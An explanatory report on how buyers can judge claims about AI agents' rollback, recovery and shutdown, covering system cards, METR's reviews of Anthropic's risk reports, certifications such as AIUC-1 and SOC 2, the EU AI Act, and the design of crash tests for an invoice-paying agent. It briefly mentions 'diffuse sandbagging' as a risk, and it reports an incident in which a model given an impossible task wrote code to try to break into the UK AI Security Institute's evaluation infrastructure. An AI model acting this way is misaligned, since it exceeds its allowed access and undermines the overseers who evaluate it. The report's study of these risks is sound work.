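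**The pass mark.** Some developers set their own thresholds. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up its own research, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for this risk among the changes since the previous edition. Such a revision may well be an improvement, but a supplier tested against an outside standard can't change the threshold on its own.

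**The tester.** HubSpot does surprisingly well here, since it hired an outside firm, but it published neither the method nor the results, so a reader learns only that a test took place. In the system card for the earlier Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. For both cards, METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR discloses this at the top of each summary.

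**Repetition.** One of METR's main tests for Mythos 5.2 is a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Outsiders can enter the competition, but they can't repeat METR's interview or look up Anthropic's answers to the questionnaire.

METR states that it assessed an early snapshot of the model, so its assessment supports a claim about the released model only if little changed in between. HubSpot's platform selects an OpenAI model automatically, so customers may be unable to tell whether the agent they run today uses the same model that PacketLabs tested.

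### Looking for rollback in the documentation

METR's part of the Mythos 5.2 card covers AI research, so it gives no evidence on whether an agent built on the model can resume or undo its work. Even a much broader test of the model could hardly settle this, because the resume faults Khan found were in the frameworks. An invoice agent with an excellent model can still repeat a payment if its framework resumes the work incorrectly.

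Anthropic's August report distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats. It argues that catastrophic harm from internal use of Anthropic's models is likely to be mitigated in both cases, and it treats "diffuse sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks) separately. "Reversible" here describes a possible catastrophe, not a product's undo function.

A system card for a particular agent would be a better place to look for tests of rollback. OpenAI published one for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. Staufer and colleagues report that its evaluations cover compliance with usage policies, attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucinations, fairness, dangerous weapons, hacking and autonomy. Their list does not include undoing an action. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. This is a sensible protection for purchases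 that may be hard to reverse, but it is a different feature from rollback.

Developers more often document how to stop an agent. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously but have none: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. If such an agent began paying the wrong suppliers, its owner would find no instructions in the documentation for stopping it. On some other business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

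A stop button limits further damage but does not reverse completed payments. The Index records only that a developer documents the button. Staufer and colleagues sometimes explored products through demos but did not test the agents' behaviour, so the figure of 20 out of 30 is based on what developers declare.

The most precise statements on rollback are in product manuals, such as those for Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's ADK, which describe the limits on rewinding. A buyer who reads only the system card could miss these statements.

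### What an audit of 30 agents found

Staufer and colleagues chose widely used, general-purpose agents that people can run without programming skills. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public documents as of 31 December 2025. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps are in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields are empty. If both totals count gaps in the same way, 56% of the fields on these subjects are empty, compared with 8% of the others. This suggests that developers are able to document their products but often choose not to on these subjects.

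The gaps are largest for business platforms, where 66% of the fields on these subjects are empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The team found information in all eight fields for Claude Code and in one field each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

Test results are rarer still:

| Evidence about the agent | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
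| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| System card specific to the agent | 4 |

The three agents with documented third-party testing are Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. The four with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini, so deciding what qualifies as an agent's system card takes some judgement. Other developers rely on documents about the underlying model, if they publish anything. Staufer and colleagues warn that these documents may falsely reassure buyers, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

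An agent with an empty field may still have been tested. A company may share its results only with customers, and the search covered only documents in English and Mandarin. Some agents will also have changed in the eleven months since. The first edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also reported ample information on capabilities and little on safety and risk management. The two editions used different selection rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure improved.

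### When an outsider reads the evidence

A result in a field can also support less than it appears to. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews of the February and August editions show what an outside reader can correct.

In February, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. The finding about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

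The miscount matters less than the small sample. Even if all 16 had answered "no", the share of similar employees who would say "yes" could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR expected Anthropic to amend the report.

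In the August report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, so its threshold had not been met. SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before. METR also had access to the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public text described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private text, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

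"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would guess that the number was so close. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

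A pass mark would not have resolved this. When a measurement's uncertainty is much larger than its distance from the threshold, "below two" and "about two" are both fair readings, and the reader needs the estimate and its uncertainty. METR's own estimate for October of how fast the models were improving on well-specified tasks was also about two, and Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

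The result can also depend on which models a document covers. In Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, an index of benchmark scores suggested that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the figure to about 1.9.

METR could reach these conclusions because Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, metrics from model training and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions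 and whether their findings depended on the redacted material, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential details that might help competitors develop AI faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models.

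Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and publishing a recipe for faster AI research could be harmful. But readers can't repeat METR's analysis, and METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The finding is still stronger than an ordinary reassurance, because METR used Anthropic's own records to correct the company, and Anthropic had little reason to supply figures that made its public report look too mild.

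The terms of a review don't always predict how much of it readers will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of their October review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Anthropic removed nothing. That review was based only on the internal version of the report, so it probably contained less that a competitor could use.

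### Sorting a card claim by claim

Cards are still useful. A benchmark score comes from runs in which the model could have failed, so it can be a real demonstration even when the developer ran the test. A good card also gives the test conditions, which a pass mark leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues' idea of breaking down results by group of people would work well for rollback if the results were broken down by type of interruption instead. For example, a card could report that LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated no steps after a pause but did repeat steps after a crash, where "LangGraph 1.2.9 passed" would mislead a buyer.

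A single card can mix well-supported statements with unsupported ones. Suppose that the vendor of the invoice agent published a card with these five sentences:

| Sentence in the card | What it is | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 2.3 paid the correct amount on 488 of 500 test invoices." | A demonstration, run by the vendor | Ask for the test invoices and rerun them |
| "An outside firm tested our security." | A declaration, because there is no result | Ask for the firm's report |
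| "The agent supports rollback." | A declaration | Ask which state it restores, then test it |
| "The underlying model scored 91% on a coding benchmark." | A demonstration about a different thing | Ignore it when judging payments |
| "We did not test crashes during a payment." | A disclosed limit | Run that test before connecting the agent to the bank |

A hurried reader would probably remember the benchmark score in the fourth row. That score doesn't support the sentence about rollback, even if both appear under the heading "Evaluation results". The vendor had little to gain from writing the last sentence, so it's probably true. It also gives the buyer a specific test to run.

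## Outside assessment, and self-declaration in other industries

A vendor that wants buyers to rely on more than its own card can pay an outside firm to assess the agent. How much a buyer learns depends on what the firm did. It may have read a policy, such as the vendor's written plan for dealing with a wrong payment. It may have inspected a setting, such as a limit on the size of each transfer. Or it may have run a test, such as killing the invoice agent's process just after the bank accepted a payment and then counting the transfers. Only the test could reveal that the agent pays twice after a crash, but the vendor can truthfully advertise an "independent assessment" in all three cases.

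### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. Companies in business similar to the invoice agent's now use it. BlackLine says it is the first agentic financial operations platform to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

The full text of the standard, in its July 2026 release, accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The standard uses all three methods:

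| Method | What AIUC-1 asks for | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a policy | A plan for false outputs that cause customers substantial financial loss, with a named owner | The plan names the person who handles a wrong payment |
| Inspecting a setting | A list of approved tools, and caps on transactions | The payment tool refuses transfers above a limit |
| Running a test | Quarterly attempts to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data | A tester tries to get an unapproved supplier paid |

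The quarterly test of tool calls is the most useful of these to a buyer. It is mandatory, and myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists the evidence a vendor needs: a report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs.

But no control in the standard mentions rollback, resuming or repeated actions. The closest is freezing the system, which AIUC gives as an example of what a failure plan might include. A separate requirement covers ways for users to pause or stop the agent, but it is optional. A vendor could apparently earn the certificate without demonstrating that its agent stops on command.

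The tool-call test would probably miss a duplicate payment too. The test checks whether the agent exceeds its authority, and an invoice agent that resumes after a crash and pays again is still using an approved tool to send an approved amount to an approved supplier. AIUC-1 has another control for quarterly outside tests of the risks on a vendor's list, so a buyer could ask the vendor to add duplicate payments to that list. That control refers to "high-risk outputs", so AIUC would have to agree that a payment counts as one.

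In its advice to regulators, AIUC recommends three practices that its own standard, AIUC-1, does not require: recurring tests of financial agents should cover recovery, someone should test whether staff can pause the system in practice, and institutions should track how long they take to reverse erroneous actions. The company does acknowledge other limits, disclosing its commercial interest in outside assurance and warning that a certificate does not show that a particular deployment is properly configured.

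The certificate can also go out of date. AIUC lists changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent, including a new model, prompt or tool. If the invoice agent's vendor switched models the day after a quarterly test, customers could be using an untested version of the agent for almost three months.

### Who picks the auditor and who pays

Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has a more basic problem with scope because it does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides which agent to submit, along with which tools and data flows. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. A vendor with one well-tested agent and five others could display the certificate on its home page and leave buyers to find out which agent it covers.

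AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares it to credit rating agencies before 2008, which charged the companies they rated and inflated their ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance discourages lax certification, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused losses.

That reply has some force, because an insurer has good reason to find out about faults. But it can respond to a fault by charging a higher premium instead of withholding the certificate, and it has no financial reason to look for faults that cause losses the policy excludes. A buyer who relies on this incentive should check whether the policy covers duplicate payments.

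In October 2026 AIUC gained a more established partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the two describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

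SOC 2 may be the more useful half for the invoice agent. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the vendor can add other categories. If it adds availability, it must test its recovery plans. If it adds processing integrity, the auditor considers whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and a duplicate payment would presumably fail on at least one of these. A recovery test usually means restoring servers and data from a backup, and the auditor examines the company's record of the exercise. So even an examination that includes availability might never involve an agent that crashes mid-payment. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, so someone could still suggest adding a test of this kind.

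### The Cloud Security Alliance's two levels

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, runs its own public registry. At level 1, the vendor answers a standard questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. Nobody else has to inspect a setting or run a test. At level 2, an outside body audits the vendor, mainly by certifying the management system the vendor uses to govern its AI.

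Much of Level 2 is still reading documents. The Cloud Security Alliance, in its guidelines for auditing companies that use AI, tells auditors to examine the policies for scheduling independent assessments, confirm that the people who run the AI systems don't control those assessments, and check that one takes place at least once a year. An auditor who follows these guidelines can establish that a company arranges assessments properly without learning what any of them found about rollback.

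The CSA does ask about rollback directly. Its Cloud Controls Matrix, on which its AI controls build, requires a process for returning to a known good state when a change causes errors. This is the fourth kind of rollback in the opening table, the return to earlier prompts or an earlier model. At level 1, a vendor with a written but unrehearsed procedure could answer "yes" in good faith. At level 2, an auditor could ask for the record of a rehearsal. A "yes" at either level doesn't mean that the vendor can recover a payment.

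### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider follows a route called internal control, with no outside body involved:

1. The provider verifies that its own quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
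2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system complies.
3. It checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years.

Some biometric systems are the main exception, and may need an outside assessor. A substantial modification requires a new assessment on either route.

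Under internal control, the provider reviews documents, and the Act also requires it to test a high-risk system against metrics chosen beforehand. The provider runs those tests and judges the results, so this is a first-party assessment. Even so, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Authorities can demand the documentation and, in limited circumstances, the source code.

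The Act has stricter shutdown requirements than AIUC-1. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing an output means something like overturning a job applicant's rejection, which is easier than recalling a bank transfer. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to make a system robust.

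These duties would probably not apply to the invoice agent, since paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. They do not yet apply even to systems on the list. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

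| Scheme | Who assesses | Basis | Rollback, recovery or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Accredited auditor and AIUC | Policies, settings and quarterly tests | Freezing the system, as an example in failure plans; a way for users to stop the agent is optional |
| SOC 2 | Accounting firm | Policies, settings and records of the vendor's own tests | Tested recovery plans, if the vendor adds availability |
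| CSA level 1 | Vendor | Vendor's own answers | A process for returning to an earlier version |
| CSA level 2 | Outside certification body | Mainly policies and records | A process for returning to an earlier version |
| EU internal control | Provider | Provider's own documents and tests | A stop procedure, and people able to reverse an output |

### The American argument about independence

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The developers are to monitor risks, set up controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to judge whether the controls work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".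 A company that builds an invoice agent on one of these developers' models has not signed the accord. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

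The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments. Tighter rules on who qualifies as an assessor would tend to favour established firms like it. Schellman was also the first auditor accredited for AIUC-1, and Desai calls AIUC's partnership with the AICPA a promising step. The article raises questions about independence but does not apply them to AIUC, which tests against a standard it wrote and insures the agents it certifies. The argument about the accord is still sound. Qualification rules would need care to avoid excluding groups like METR, a research nonprofit rather than an audit firm, whose review showed that Anthropic's public report had understated its progress.

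The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, 2026) that independent assessment, if badly designed, could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

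In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues measured the effect of that law by checking 391 employers, and found that 18 had published an audit. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. AIUC-1 has a similar weakness as long as vendors decide what counts as an agent.

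A companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to know. This is a serious problem for properties such as fairness or honesty. Whether an agent makes duplicate payments is much easier to assess, because a tester can count transfers. It is one of the few properties of agents that an assessor could measure with confidence, but the current schemes leave it out.

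### Choosing auditors by lot, and what auditors lack

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, and companies that opted in would pay fees to fund it. The proposal is mainly about testing AI models before release, but the same arrangement could work for agents.

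There is good evidence from another field that this can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show that neutral assignment would be enough without the repeat measurements.

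The proposal's weak point is that the fee is opt-in. A vendor whose rollback doesn't work has good reason not to join unless customers or regulators insist that it does. Vendors that did join would at least send a signal that is costly to fake.

Even a neutral auditor needs agreed standards of quality, people with the right mix of skills, and access to information about the systems being assessed. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that independent assessors lack all three. Developers may withhold information to protect trade secrets or security. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but notes that independent assessors make up a relatively small part of it. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its plans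 may not be current policy, but the shortages are unlikely to have disappeared in a year.

Lack of access would limit a test of the invoice agent. An auditor who sees only the finished payments could count duplicates but could not choose when the crash happens. To do that, the auditor needs control of the process, a test account at the bank, and confirmation of which version is running.

### Fifteen fictitious products

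Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, shows the risk of checking only paperwork. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the scheme with invented companies and products and published the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010).

GAO investigators created four fictitious manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three. The approved products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies later contacted the fictitious manufacturers because the programme listed them as partners.

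The programme approved 88% of the 17 products that got an answer. The GAO was measuring how often the scheme would accept a false declaration, which is the figure that matters most to a seller considering one. The result does not show that 88% of real Energy Star labels were false, or even that many were. Most manufacturers did make real products and may have tested them properly.

From 2011, Energy Star required manufacturers to have their products tested in recognised laboratories and certified by a third party. Agent registries that check only whether a card has the right fields are roughly where Energy Star was before the GAO's test. Nobody seems to have submitted 20 fictitious agents to a registry and published the results, though the experiment would cost little.

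### Privacy labels and what apps send

Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its App Store to have a label stating what data they collect. Developers fill in the labels themselves. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba et al., 2022) compared the labels of 1,759 iPhone apps with the apps' contents and network traffic. About 22% of the apps had labels stating that they collected no data. Of these, roughly 80% contained at least one tracking library, and about 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as someone opened them.

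The label was not worthless, because about 92% of the apps that admitted collecting data also contacted a tracking company at launch. These figures make it possible to estimate the quantity that was missing from the surveys of agents, namely how often a product without a property declares it. Write $N$ for "the label declares no data collection" and $T$ for "the app contacts a tracking company":

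$$P(N \mid T) \approx \frac{0.22 \times 0.69}{0.22 \times 0.69 + 0.78 \times 0.92} \approx 0.17$$

$$P(N \mid \text{not } T) \approx \frac{0.22 \times 0.31}{0.22 \times 0.31 + 0.78 \times 0.08} \approx 0.52$$

About one in six apps that contacted a tracker declared that they collected nothing, compared with about half of those that contacted none. Apps that contacted no tracker were therefore about three times as likely to carry this clean label. The ratio was two in the invented rollback example earlier, so the clean label is somewhat more informative than that declaration. Most apps with the clean label still contacted a tracker, because trackers were so common.

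The estimate is rough because Apple allows some exceptions to what a developer must declare, so an app that contacts a tracking company may still have an accurate label. False labels may also be honest mistakes, since many developers add another company's software to their apps without knowing everything it sends.

### Software prepared for the test

A mandatory outside test would have stopped the petrol alarm clock, but it did not stop eClinicalWorks, a seller of medical records software. Certification was valuable because US doctors could receive federal payments for using certified software. Among other requirements, the software had to be able to find any drug's code in a standard national list.

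According to the US Department of Justice's May 2017 announcement, the company wrote the 16 codes that the test required directly into its software, which passed even though it could not look up the rest. The department also alleged that the software sometimes failed to record users' actions accurately and did not reliably check for dangerous drug combinations. The company and three of its executives and founders agreed to pay $155 million, without any court finding them liable.

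The certifying body was an outside organisation, and it did run a test. The weakness was that the company knew the inputs beforehand. Suppose the tester had instead drawn 16 codes at random from a list of 10,000. Software that knew only 16 codes would almost certainly have failed on the first. Smaller gaps are harder to find, since software that handled 90% of the codes would still pass all 16 draws with a probability of

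$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

A vendor could prepare an agent in the same way. If a public test of resuming always crashed the process after the second step, the vendor could save extra records at that point and nowhere else. The test messages in the A2A kit have recognisable identifiers, which would make special treatment even easier. Testers can reduce the problem by varying the amounts, suppliers and timing of the crash, and by keeping these choices secret until the run.

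The eClinicalWorks case began when a technician who worked with the software for New York City sued under a law that rewards people who report fraud against the government. No certifier discovered what the company had done. The technician received about $30 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers independent verification and whistleblower protection in the same subtitle, which seems sensible.

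### When self-declaration is good enough

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves a car before it goes on sale. This complicates the Federation of American Scientists' opening claim that nowhere would consumers simply rely on carmakers' own assessments of safety, although independent organisations do publish the crash-test ratings that car buyers read. US law requires children's products, including toys, to pass tests in accepted laboratories, whereas the EU lets toymakers declare conformity themselves if recognised standards cover all the relevant risks.

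Cost is one reason for allowing this. Suppose that an outside test of rollback costs $20,000 and catches 90% of products whose rollback does not work. In the invented example used earlier, 25% of vendors that declared rollback did not have it. If a failure would cost the buyer an amount $L$, the test saves an average of

$$0.25 \times 0.9 \times L = 0.225\,L$$

so it is worth paying for only if $L$ is more than about $89,000. An agent that reports the weather will never come close to that. An agent that pays large invoices might do so in its first week. Sharing also changes the result. If 20 customers split the cost of one test, it pays for itself once a failure would cost each of them about $4,400, provided that they all use the agent in much the same way. Desai concedes that assessments too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market.

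The other reason is speed. A vendor may change its prompts every week, and outside auditors can hardly keep up, but the vendor can run its own tests automatically before each release. A self-declaration based on this morning's test of the current version may be better evidence than a certificate from last year's audit of an older one.

The carmakers' system works because other things stand behind the declaration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, as any customer would, and tests them. A carmaker whose cars fail can face a recall and fines, and the agency can demand its records. A vendor's declaration deserves similar trust only under similar conditions:

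- **Market checks.** Someone independent has to obtain the product through the normal channels and test it, without warning the supplier. Energy Star's weakness in 2010 was that nobody looked at the product before approving it.
- **Penalties.** A false declaration has to cost more than it earns, as the settlement with eClinicalWorks probably did.
- **Access to records.** The checker has to be able to find out which version the supplier tested, how, and with what result.

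Agents mostly lack these conditions today. Khan's tests of frameworks were a kind of market check, but no public body seems to buy agents and test them. The EU's system will provide penalties and access to records from December 2027, though only for high-risk uses. A company that buys the invoice agent before then can create some of the conditions itself by negotiating the right to run its own tests and to see the vendor's results. It already has the bank's record of every transfer.

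## Evidence that makes a declaration a verified claim

A company that has won the right to test the invoice agent still needs a claim specific enough to test. "Supports rollback" is too vague, because almost no result could contradict it.

### Rewriting the promise

The company can start by asking the vendor which state the agent restores, after which failures, how quickly, and which external effects it leaves alone. Suppose the vendor replies:

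> If version 2.3 crashes at any point, or the manager rejects its work, an operator can return the run's saved state and the accounts entries it made to any earlier checkpoint within five minutes. Payments and emails stay sent, and the operator gets a list of them. The run makes at most one transfer per invoice, however often it restarts or receives the same approval, provided the bank rejects repeated payment references.

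Each part of this can turn out to be false:

| Part of the claim | Result that would disprove it |
|---|---|
| Restores the saved state and the run's own entries | An entry keeps its later value |
| Works after a crash at any point | The operator cannot roll back after one particular crash |
| Takes no more than five minutes | A restore takes six |
| Lists payments and emails already sent | The list leaves out a transfer |
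| Makes at most one transfer per invoice | The bank shows two |

The new wording promises less than the advertisement seemed to. A company that wants its money back after a mistaken payment needs a separate promise about refunds.

The condition at the end of the vendor's claim is worth confirming with the company's bank. A rollback can reset the accounts entry to "unpaid", so the bank's check on references may be all that prevents a second transfer. If the bank makes no such check, the vendor's claim is still true, but it offers the company no protection.

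### Designing the test

The tester needs a disposable copy of the accounts database, a mailbox, and a test account at a bank that checks references. The effect ledger runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no password for it. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why this precaution is reasonable. The institute gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

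The ledger should record every payment request as well as every completed transfer. If the agent sends the same reference twice and the bank rejects the second request, the claim holds, but the company learns that the claim depends on the bank rejecting duplicates.

**Crash points.** The tester stops the run just after each event that leaves a lasting trace:

| Last event before the crash | Transfers so far | Correct result after recovery |
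|---|---|---|
| Agent saves the invoice details | 0 | Agent waits for approval, then pays once |
| Agent saves the manager's approval | 0 | One transfer |
| Bank accepts the payment | 1 | Still one transfer |
| Agent saves the bank's answer | 1 | Still one transfer |
| Accounts entry changes to "paid" | 1 | Still one transfer, and the entry ends as "paid" |
| Mail server accepts the email | 1 | Still one transfer; a second email would not break the claim |

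The third row is the hardest. It is the gap in which Khan saw duplicates even from DBOS.

At each of the six points, the tester either kills the process or cuts its network connection. The operator then either resumes from the latest checkpoint or rolls back to the one before and continues. Testing every combination makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases. In every run, the tester adds an unrelated invoice to the accounts, as a colleague might. If a rollback deletes that invoice, the agent has restored more than "its own" entries.

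In one further case, a second copy of the approval arrives after the payment has finished. In another, two copies arrive at once through separate processes, and the test bank takes five seconds to answer so that any fault like the one Khan found has time to appear. A final run has no interference and must end with exactly one transfer, to catch an agent that never pays.

**Broken versions.** A test that has never failed anything may be unable to. Before trusting it, the tester runs it on versions of the agent with deliberate faults, such as these:

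- A version that makes up a new payment reference after every restart. The third crash point should produce two transfers.
- A version that restores the saved state, leaves the accounts entry alone and reports success.
- A version that restores the whole database from a copy and so deletes the colleague's invoice.

If the first version passes, the crash may come too late, or the ledger may be counting invoices instead of transfers. Someone who has not seen the test should write a few more faults, because Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks did much worse on damage that wasn't used to develop them.

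### When one run of each case is enough

Suppose that version 2.3 passes all 27 cases. The claim covers a crash "at any point", and the tester has tried six.

Safety engineers can close such gaps with an assurance case, in which an argument from evidence justifies each claim about a system. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) advocate making every step of that argument deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, though they accept that this can require additional evidence. Here the missing premise is that no other crash point could give a different result. The tester can support it by tracing an ordinary run and listing every write to disk, the database, the bank and the mail server. If the trace shows a write that isn't in the table, the table needs another row.

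For faults in ordinary code, this kind of coverage matters more than repetition. CrewAI repeated a finished step every time Khan restored the checkpoint, so a single run would have revealed the fault. Running the same 24 crash cases 300 times would add very little. The tester would learn more from new cases, such as a second crash during recovery from the first, which gives 36 combinations if each crash can occur at six points.

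### When it takes hundreds of runs

A language model may act differently each time it runs. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) measured how closely repeated outputs from nine models matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's actions varied, because outputs can differ only in wording.

Suppose the agent sometimes decides, after a restart, to issue a fresh payment under a new reference. Let $p$ be the chance of this in any one recovery. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

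$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Zhou gives the general form, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. In the last column below, we assume that the company's agent crashes 20 times a year.

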